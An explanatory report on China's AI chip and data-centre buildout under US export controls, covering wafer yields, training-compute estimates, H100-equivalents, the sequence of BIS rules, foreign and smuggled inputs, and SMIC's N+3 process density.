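# China's domestic AI chips and data centres under US export controls, and the fab capacity that frontier training would need

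## What does it take to make the computing power for a frontier AI model?

China's domestic AI chip industry consists of companies that design, manufacture and operate AI processors with as few foreign parts as they can. It has grown quickly since 2022, when the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend line. SMIC, the country's leading contract manufacturer, makes chips designed by Huawei and others, and CXMT is China's largest memory chip maker. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most leading AI developers use, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them.

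A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training one means adjusting its parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, through repeated calculations on a huge body of text and other data. This takes tens of thousands of AI chips working together for weeks or months. Making and running those chips depends on a chain of factories and other sites, and a shortage at any of them limits the computing power available.

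### From blank wafer to running cluster

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. It starts as a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. Its machines deposit or remove material, coat the surface with a light-sensitive chemical, and shine light through a mask that works as a stencil. The industry measures a fab's capacity by the number of wafers it starts each month.

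A process node, such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", is a generation of chipmaking technology. Smaller numbers mean denser transistors, though they no longer correspond to any one measurement on the chip. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer. About 20 of them need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly use 193 nm light. China can buy some DUV machines but no EUV machines.

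After printing, a saw cuts the wafer into separate rectangles of silicon called dies. A logic die, which does the arithmetic, can't be larger than roughly 850 mm² because the lithography machine exposes a field of only 26 by 33 mm at a time.

Memory comes from different factories, run by companies such as SK Hynix, Samsung and CXMT. They make DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. For AI chips, they stack DRAM dies and wire them together into high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. The stack must sit very close to the logic die, since thousands of fine wires run between them. Advanced packaging connects them by mounting logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

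The finished accelerator then goes into a server with ordinary processors, a power supply and network links. Nvidia's most common Blackwell system, the NVL72, is a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. Each accelerator can send 900 gigabytes per second to others in the rack, but only 100 gigabytes per second outside it. Engineers call the accelerators that share the fastest network a scale-up domain, and try to keep the heaviest communication inside it.

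Finally, the chips need a building and electricity. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because the servers, networks and facility also use power.

These stages take very different amounts of time. Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one. Amazon has built some data centres in eight months. Epoch AI assumes that even in a working supply chain, five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it.

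### How many working dies a wafer gives

A round wafer cannot hold a whole number of rectangles without waste, so the count of complete dies is smaller than wafer area divided by die area. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use a common estimate:

gross dies per wafer ≈ π(D/2)² / A − πD / √(2A)

Here D is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The subtracted term is the edge correction. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,686 mm². For a 400 mm² die the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3, or 143 whole dies. For an 800 mm² die it gives 88.4 − 23.6, or 64. Doubling the die's area therefore reduces the number of dies per wafer by slightly more than half, even before accounting for defects.

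Defects make the difference much larger. Yield is the share of dies that work. *SIAM* (2021), a simulator for AI chips that combine several dies, uses the simplest yield model, which assumes that defects fall at random with an average density d. A die of area A then has d × A defects on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−dA), so yield falls exponentially with area.

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those dies work, the same process would yield only 12% working dies at 800 mm². The 70% is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's process, and corresponds to about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. For comparison, the table includes a defect density of 0.04, the middle of the range that Du and colleagues use for the much older 28 nm node.

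| | 400 mm² die | 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Gross dies per wafer | 143 | 64 |
| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 35% | 12% |
| Good dies per wafer | about 50 | about 8 |
| Yield at 0.04 defects per cm² | 85% | 73% |
| Good dies per wafer | about 122 | about 46 |

Two 400 mm² dies hold as much silicon as one 800 mm² die. At the higher defect density, a wafer gives 25 working pairs of the small dies but only 8 working large ones. At the lower density the gap is much narrower, with 61 pairs against 46 large dies. Designers using an immature process therefore have a stronger reason to choose small dies. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 accelerator to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950 of 2026.

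The simple model probably underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so several may land on one die and none on its neighbours. Both Du and colleagues and *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for multi-die chips, therefore use a negative binomial formula, yield = (1 + dA/α)^(−α), in which a small α means strong clustering. With α = 2 and the same 70% starting point, the 800 mm² die yields 22% instead of 12%. Designers can also switch off a faulty block and sell the rest of the die as a slower product. An estimate of chip output based on one assumed yield can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

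Further losses come in packaging. For a chip with a single die, *Chiplet Actuary* multiplies the yields of the wafer, the die, the packaging and the final test, but it notes that multi-die products need a more careful calculation. Manufacturers test dies on the wafer and package only those that pass, so a bad die usually wastes no other parts. A bad bond may also waste the good parts in the package. If a package has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and each of the ten attachments succeeds 99% of the time, about one package in ten fails. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) adds a separate chance of failure where the interposer joins the board-like substrate beneath it.

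### From chips to training compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) that a training run performs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the standard way to estimate it from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is its theoretical maximum rate, and utilisation is the share of that rate a training run achieves. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator, has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts at their rated 700 watts each, and the whole site would need roughly 140 megawatts.

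Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word), so 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 57 trillion tokens. Where a developer publishes both the hardware and the model's size, each estimate can be used to check the other.

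Halving utilisation reduces a run's total compute as much as losing half the chips, but utilisation is the hardest term in the hardware formula for outsiders to observe. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming above 40%. Actual utilisation can be much lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21% in steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300, one of the newer Blackwell chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow period after each restart. At 18%, the 100,000-chip run above would deliver 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half the first figure.

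Much of the loss comes from waiting. No single chip can hold a frontier model, so engineers split the work across many chips, which must keep exchanging results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this communication at 10–15% of the time on only 64 chips. Dividing a model's layers into four stages leaves chips idle for another 15–25%, because later stages wait for earlier ones. On a 512-chip cluster, assigning machines at random can congest the network and slow a job two- or threefold.

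Manufacturers quote different peak speeds for different number formats, and the speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits halves. They also often quote "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Most training is dense, so it doesn't get this speedup. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) takes Nvidia's figure of 360 quadrillion sparse 16-bit operations per second for a 72-chip rack, halves it to get the dense speed, and divides by 72 to get 2.5 quadrillion operations per second per chip. Some chips cannot reach even their advertised dense speed. *LLMQ* (2025), which presents software for training on cheaper Nvidia hardware, found that one large matrix multiplication on an L40S card ran at about three quarters of the advertised speed, even with no network involved.

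### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts different kinds of chips into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. It divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The better-equipped version of Huawei's Ascend 950 peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations per second, so it counts as about half an H100.

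The unit separates the speed of each chip from the number of chips a company makes, which headlines often merge. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026 and that each will have roughly a seventh of the speed, which leaves Huawei's total computing power some 25 times smaller. A chip count alone would show only a fourfold gap. Chip counts may also differ in whether they count dies or packages. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs, he meant six million dies in three million packages.

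Epoch AI itself calls the H100-equivalent measure an imperfect proxy. The measure's most obvious omission is memory. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies and the same H100-equivalent value, but one moves 1.6 terabytes per second to and from memory and the other moves 4. The second is far more useful for work that spends most of its time fetching data. The measure also leaves out networking, which largely determines whether 50,000 chips can work as one machine.

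H100-equivalents also leave out differences in software. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. The tests involved serving a trained model, not training one, but they show how much performance can differ between systems with equal ratings. Since Nvidia's software is more mature than Huawei's, H100-equivalents probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's.

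The result can also depend on the number format. A chip sold by Cambricon, a Chinese designer that competes with Huawei, counts as 0.26 of an H100 based on its reported 8-bit speed, but 0.35 based on its reported 16-bit speed.

### The scarcest input sets output

Since every accelerator needs logic dies, memory and packaging together, a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another:

accelerators ≤ the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per package), (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package) and (packages the assembly lines can handle)

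Suppose a fab produces 10,000 wafers with 50 good dies each, and an accelerator needs two dies and four HBM stacks. The fab's dies would be enough for 250,000 accelerators. But if memory makers deliver only 400,000 stacks, at most 100,000 accelerators can be built, even if the fab doubles its output. Servers, network equipment and power then limit how many of those can run.

By Patel's count, one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's new Rubin chips takes nearly three memory wafers for each logic wafer, with about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, 55,000 at 3 nm and 6,000 at 5 nm. The 3 nm figure looks high. That many wafers would hold about 3.5 million dies of 800 mm², enough for 1.8 million two-die packages. One gigawatt would give each package less than 600 watts, but a current Nvidia flagship alone draws over 1,000. Defective dies and the other chips in the rack would explain part of the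 difference. If the true 3 nm figure is lower, the ratio of memory to logic wafers is even higher.

The scarcest input changes over time. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* named advanced packaging and HBM as the constraints on world chip supply. Patel describes the bottleneck shifting from packaging to power and data centres and then, by 2026, back to the chips themselves, because fabs take the longest to build. The sequence is different in China, where Epoch AI finds that HBM is the constraint on Huawei in 2026.

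The proportions can vary somewhat, because a designer short of one input can change the chip to use less of it. Huawei appears to have done so with the slower version of the Ascend 950, which probably uses a cheaper and more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM. Huawei could also use less memory per unit of computing speed, but each gigabyte would then need more logic silicon, and the shortage could move from memory to SMIC's wafers.

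## What do the restrictions block, what still gets through, and how far did they cause the buildout?

US export controls now cover almost every part of that supply chain: finished accelerators, HBM, chipmaking machines, and computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. The US introduced these controls in rounds over seven years. Each round left something uncovered, and Chinese companies bought large amounts of it before the next round.

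### The controls in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Anyone exporting a controlled product needs a licence from BIS, which has usually started from a "presumption of denial" for advanced chips going to China.

The first controls targeted one company, Huawei. In May 2019 BIS put it on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send it American technology. In 2020 BIS extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools or software, and Huawei lost its manufacturer, TSMC.

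In October 2022 BIS extended its restrictions from one company to the whole of China. According to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, China could no longer buy any AI chip that at least matched Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. The restrictions also covered chipmaking machines, and BIS later described the aim as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, which China could still buy.

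Two rules of October 2023 closed that gap. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covered chipmaking machines. The other rule changed the performance limits for chips and, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia then cut its Chinese product down much further, to the H20, which has fast memory but less than a sixth of the H100's processing power.

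In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as a separate part and to more chipmaking equipment. A companion rule added more than 140 names to the Entity List. Direct product rules let Washington control goods made abroad using certain American technology or equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* describes two new ones, one for chipmaking machines and one for goods destined for certain listed companies. BIS announced the package on 2 December, but Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes that compliance for some items became compulsory only on 31 December.

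In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required contract chip manufacturers and packaging companies to make new checks on their customers. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule that month, creating a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

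Policy on finished chips then changed several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, and in July it let them resume. It declined to allow the B30A, a Chinese version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell, but on 8 December it announced that China could buy the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms from 15 January. BIS would review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples before export. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff as a condition.

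The easier treatment applied only to buyers inside China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' overseas offices. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences.

### The November 2026 rule and the bills in Congress

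Under the newest rule, which covers renting, an exporter needs a licence from 19 November 2026 if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 H100s, less than 1% of the 100,000-chip training run in the previous section. Linked data centres count together, so splitting the work among them does not avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already providing this much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

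The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries with new requirements.

National Law Review points out that the rule covers exported chips, so it still allows a Chinese company to rent time in a data centre inside the United States.

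BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS may now regard the existing contracts of companies that relied on that advice as violations.

Congress may soon add to these restrictions. On 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Match Act targets chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would make it possible to tell which country an exported chip is in. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences, at least in the version described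 in Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). None of the three was law by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. A separate Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over rented computing, has passed only the House.

### Foreign parts inside Chinese chips

Huawei's recent accelerators have relied heavily on foreign factories. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of the controls. TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI puts the purchase at roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers.

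The two figures are reasonably consistent. By the formula in the previous section, a wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², the size Huawei used. If 70% of them worked, 2.9 million good dies would take about 52,000 wafers. That works out to $9,700 per wafer, close to the commonly quoted price of a TSMC 7 nm wafer.

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was enough for two years of production. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Even if one package in five failed, those shipments needed at most about 2.8 million dies. SMIC made some of them, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026. But the shipment figures for these years are not evidence of how well SMIC was doing, because Huawei could have shipped as many chips without it. McGuire raises the possibility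 that SMIC made few or none of the dies.

The memory was foreign too. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the single month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and their enforcement. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million and tracks where they went:

- It assumes that Huawei received 80%, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each.
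- By the end of 2025 Huawei had built about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. With a fifth of packages failing, they used 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million would make about 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up in 2026.

Huawei's dies were enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses, and its memory was enough for about 1.6 million, so the two supplies matched closely.

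### Nvidia chips: bought, rented and smuggled

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 790,000 A800s and H800s sold to China before the October 2023 rule stopped the sales. For 2024 and 2025 it projects another 1.9 million H20s and B20s (the B20 was a planned Blackwell-based chip). The projection is probably too high, because the H20 ban interrupted sales in 2025 and the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

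The best figures for the H200 are export approvals. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports on licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. The records show that the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced Nvidia and AMD AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them were H200s, they would roughly equal Huawei's 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents. But the approved chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. It still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland.

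Rented computing is much harder to measure. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips after 2023, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. The imports show that the trade was large, but not how much of the capacity Chinese companies used. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that in November Nvidia told operators to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. Under such a limit, a site with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the new H100 threshold.

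Estimates of smuggling are weaker still. CSIS leaves smuggled accelerators out of its count because they are hard to quantify. Epoch AI estimates smuggled HBM from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. That would be enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 Ascend 950s in 2026, but Epoch calls its figures highly speculative and treats them as a scenario.

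The table shows these channels in H100-equivalents where the sources allow it. It counts a 910C as 0.8 of an H100, the value that Epoch AI's totals imply.

| Channel | Volume | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies with foreign HBM | Up to 1.45 million 910Cs, or 1.16 million after packaging losses | 0.9 million |
| A800 and H800 sales | 790,000 chips | 0.25 to 0.8 million, depending on the mix |
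| H20 and B20 sales, 2024–25 | 1.9 million chips, projected | 0.3 million if all were H20s |
| Licences from December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 chips approved | 0.9 million if all were H200s and all arrived |
| Smuggled HBM, 2025–26 | Memory for 230,000 Ascends | 0.16 million, speculative |
| Smuggled accelerators | No reliable figure | Unknown |
| Overseas rental | No reliable figure | Unknown |

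The controls clearly changed what China could buy much more than they stopped it buying.

### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry or slow it down?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that the controls gave Chinese chip designers a protected market. Before the controls, China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue. Customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips had to spend some of that money on Chinese chips, and Huawei could invest it in better products. McGuire reports that the US allowed H200 sales partly because some officials worried that Huawei was becoming a real competitor.

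There is some evidence for this. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The controls may also have helped Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks the controls have slowed Huawei overall, but it describes how they push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips. As these developers work, they expose faults in Huawei's software, and fixing those faults makes the chips more attractive to other developers.

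But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and a second in 2019, and its Made in China 2025 programme, published in 2015, included targets for self-sufficiency. Huawei was also designing accelerators before it lost access to TSMC. So the 2022 controls can at most have made an existing effort faster and larger.

The United States never stopped China from importing ordinary DRAM, yet the Chinese memory maker CXMT has expanded to about 250,000 wafers a month, with help from the third state chip fund. State money and commercial ambition were evidently enough to build a very large memory maker without a cutoff of foreign chips. They might have been enough to build advanced logic factories too, although CXMT had the advantage of buying most of its equipment abroad.

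McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the White House, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the controls have held China back, citing Huawei's history. Huawei's 2019 accelerator, made by TSMC, was on paper the most powerful in the world. By his account, Huawei made no AI chips after losing access to TSMC until 2024, and the one it then produced compared much worse with its rivals. This is good evidence that losing TSMC hurt Huawei, because it compares the same designer before and after. It is weaker evidence about the 2022 controls, which came two years after the cut-off and covered different things.

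Both men have an interest in the answer, since Huang wants to sell chips in China and McGuire served in the administration that imposed most of the controls. McGuire argues that the current policy gives Nvidia a reason to exaggerate how good Huawei's chips are, because officials will permit only chips slightly better than China's best. He and his interviewer reject Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" as plainly false.

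In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 if it depended on Chinese HBM, against more than 5 million if memory were unlimited. That seventeenfold difference shows the effect of the HBM shortage alone. The larger figure takes SMIC's factories as given, and if earlier controls encouraged China to build them, part of the 5 million is a result of controls. It also assumes that customers would want 5 million Ascends, though many would probably have chosen Nvidia's chips if those had been freely on sale.

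Patel and colleagues also underestimated how far Huawei could adapt. They expected Ascend production to fall in 2026, assuming no smuggling, but Epoch AI now estimates that it will nearly double to 1.5 million units. The controls have limited the supply of these chips and also made them worse, because half use slower, non-HBM memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models. Most of the rest use foreign HBM, and only about 240,000 depend on Chinese HBM.

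The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because one is mainly about demand and the other about supply. Epoch AI observes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and that domestic HBM can't meet the needs of Chinese chip designers. While Huawei is short of memory, extra customers can't increase its chip output this year. They provide money and a reason to invest, but that investment may take years to produce any chips. There is fairly strong evidence that controls on TSMC's services and HBM reduced the total computing power of the AI chips China made in 2025 and 2026. It is much less certain that the controls will increase what it makes in 2030.

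Better evidence on investment would help settle that. If SMIC, Huawei and their suppliers were already planning most of today's factories before October 2022, the protected market matters less than Huang believes. If the plans grew sharply afterwards, and grew more for AI chips than for products China could still import, his case is stronger. Order data would provide another test. If he is right, Chinese companies should have cut their Ascend orders when the H20 returned in July 2025 and when H200 licences began, then increased them when sales stopped. However, Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid foreign chips would make it hard to separate what buyers wanted from what they were allowed to buy.

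## How many advanced logic wafers can China make?

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was due to run out in 2026, so its output now depends much more on Chinese logic factories. SMIC runs nearly all of the advanced ones. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes how AI chip designers are competing for SMIC's lines. Published estimates of how many wafers those lines handle differ by more than a factor of two.

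### Printing 7 nm-class chips with DUV light

Chip engineers describe how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The DUV machines that SMIC uses can print lines at a pitch of about 80 nm in one exposure, but the finest wiring in SMIC's newest process has a pitch of 32.5 nm. SMIC closes that gap with multi-patterning. The basic version, self-aligned double patterning, works like this:

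1. The lithography machine prints lines at an 80 nm pitch, and an etching machine carves them into a temporary layer.
2. Another machine coats the wafer with a thin film. Etching removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of every line.
3. A further etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, so the pitch is 40 nm.
4. The walls act as a stencil for etching the layer underneath.

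Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 and 3 on the walls, which halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Huawei phone chip. They worked out that SMIC prints the pattern for its transistor fins (thin ridges of silicon) at a pitch of 128 nm, then halves the pitch twice to get 32 nm. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs extra exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap.

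If a layer needs one exposure for its lines and two for the cuts, it takes about three times as long on the lithography machine as a layer printed in one exposure. The wafer also makes extra trips through the deposition, etching and inspection machines. A fab with a fixed set of machines therefore starts fewer wafers a month as its process gets finer, so a capacity figure for one process doesn't apply to a finer one.

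Alignment gets harder too, because every cut has to land on the right line. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, the Dutch manufacturer ASML is not allowed to sell China machines that align layers more accurately than 1.5 nm, while its best machines align them to within 1 nm. If four exposures each miss by 1.5 nm independently, the typical combined error is 3 nm, on wires only 21.5 to 24 nm wide. The widths probably vary because of quadruple patterning, which turns small differences in film thickness into differences between neighbouring wires.

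Finally, each extra step is another chance to create a defect, and these losses compound just as they do in packaging.

### N+2, N+3 and the Kirin 9030

SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Huawei returned to making its own flagship phone chips in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, which is built on N+2. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes N+2 as reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, which also did not use EUV lithography.

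SMIC's N+3 process appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) measured the chip's structures and found that N+3 is a shrunken version of the 7 nm process, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

Ahmad and Wagner later compared the Kirin with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that does use EUV. The N+2 figures in the table below were calculated from the percentage reductions they give, and the density figure is based on the assumption that only the size of the basic circuit cell changed.

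| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a basic circuit cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of the next layer up | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC has slightly passed TSMC's N6 in density. But it needs quadruple patterning for the lowest wiring layer, while TSMC needs only double patterning. SMIC also saves space through design, for example by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the transistor's active area instead of beside it.

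The 32.5 nm wiring is tighter than the 36 nm wiring in Intel's latest laptop chips, which use its much more advanced 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner warn against concluding much from this, because that layer only makes short connections inside a cell. Intel can use looser wiring there because it has moved the power lines to the back of the chip.

A chip's manufacturing process also affects its speed and power use. Apple's small, low-power phone core is 20% faster than the Kirin's best core on integer work and draws 1 watt, compared with the Kirin's 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, so the comparison doesn't show how much is due to SMIC's process. But N+3 has a worse trade-off between voltage and speed than TSMC's newer processes, so a data centre full of accelerators made on it would use more electricity for the same work.

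### Density, and why Huawei's numbers are higher

Chinese AI chips compete with Nvidia's Rubin, which uses TSMC's N3P process rather than N6. Epoch AI puts N3P's density at 224 million transistors per mm², against 113 million for SMIC's N+3. An N+3 wafer therefore holds about half as many transistors as an N3P wafer, before any difference in yield.

Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two through 2030 as both companies move to newer processes. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach 138 million transistors per mm² and an N+5 about 164 million. N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on two more wiring layers, so achieving part of the 20% gain in density might reduce the number of wafers the same machines can make.

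Huawei's own transistor density figures are much higher. He Tingbo, who runs its chip business, gives 155 million transistors per mm² for its 2025 phone chips and 238 million for 2026, according to KrASIA's *Huawei proposes "Tau scaling law" to extend chip advances beyond Moore's law*. The 2025 chip is the Kirin 9030, which Ahmad and Wagner measured at 113.4 million per mm².

Nearly all of that difference comes from the formula. The standard measure is a weighted average over two common types of circuit. In Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), the consultant Wu Zihao calculates that Huawei uses a larger coefficient, which raises its results by 35.7%. Dividing Huawei's 155 by 1.357 gives 114, almost exactly the teardown figure.

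The jump to 238 million comes instead from how Huawei counts transistors. Its 2026 phone chip, the Kirin 9050, is the first to use LogicFolding, which splits the logic between two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. The standard formula gives 175 million, and neither layer is denser than before. Ahmad and Wagner find that AMD's stacked MI450X accelerator would reach 460 million by Huawei's method, well above the 295 million that Huawei's 2031 target comes to under the standard formula.

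Stacking can shorten wires and save power, but it doesn't reduce the number of wafers needed. At 1.535 times the density, a chip with the same number of transistors has 65% of the old footprint, so two full layers use 1.3 times as much silicon as the old chip. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives a similar footprint, 62.5% of the previous chip's. Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend chip until 2030, so the relevant density for AI chips over the next few years is N+3's 113 million, or N+4's 138 million once that arrives.

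### What is known about yield

SMIC doesn't publish yields for these processes, and most public statements about them are vague. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report, cites analysts who call SMIC's 7 nm yields weak, and Patel and colleagues call them poor. 3DTested quotes a TechInsights analyst who expects "significant yield challenges" for N+3 because of its tightly packed wiring, but this prediction is based on the chip's structure rather than a count of working dies.

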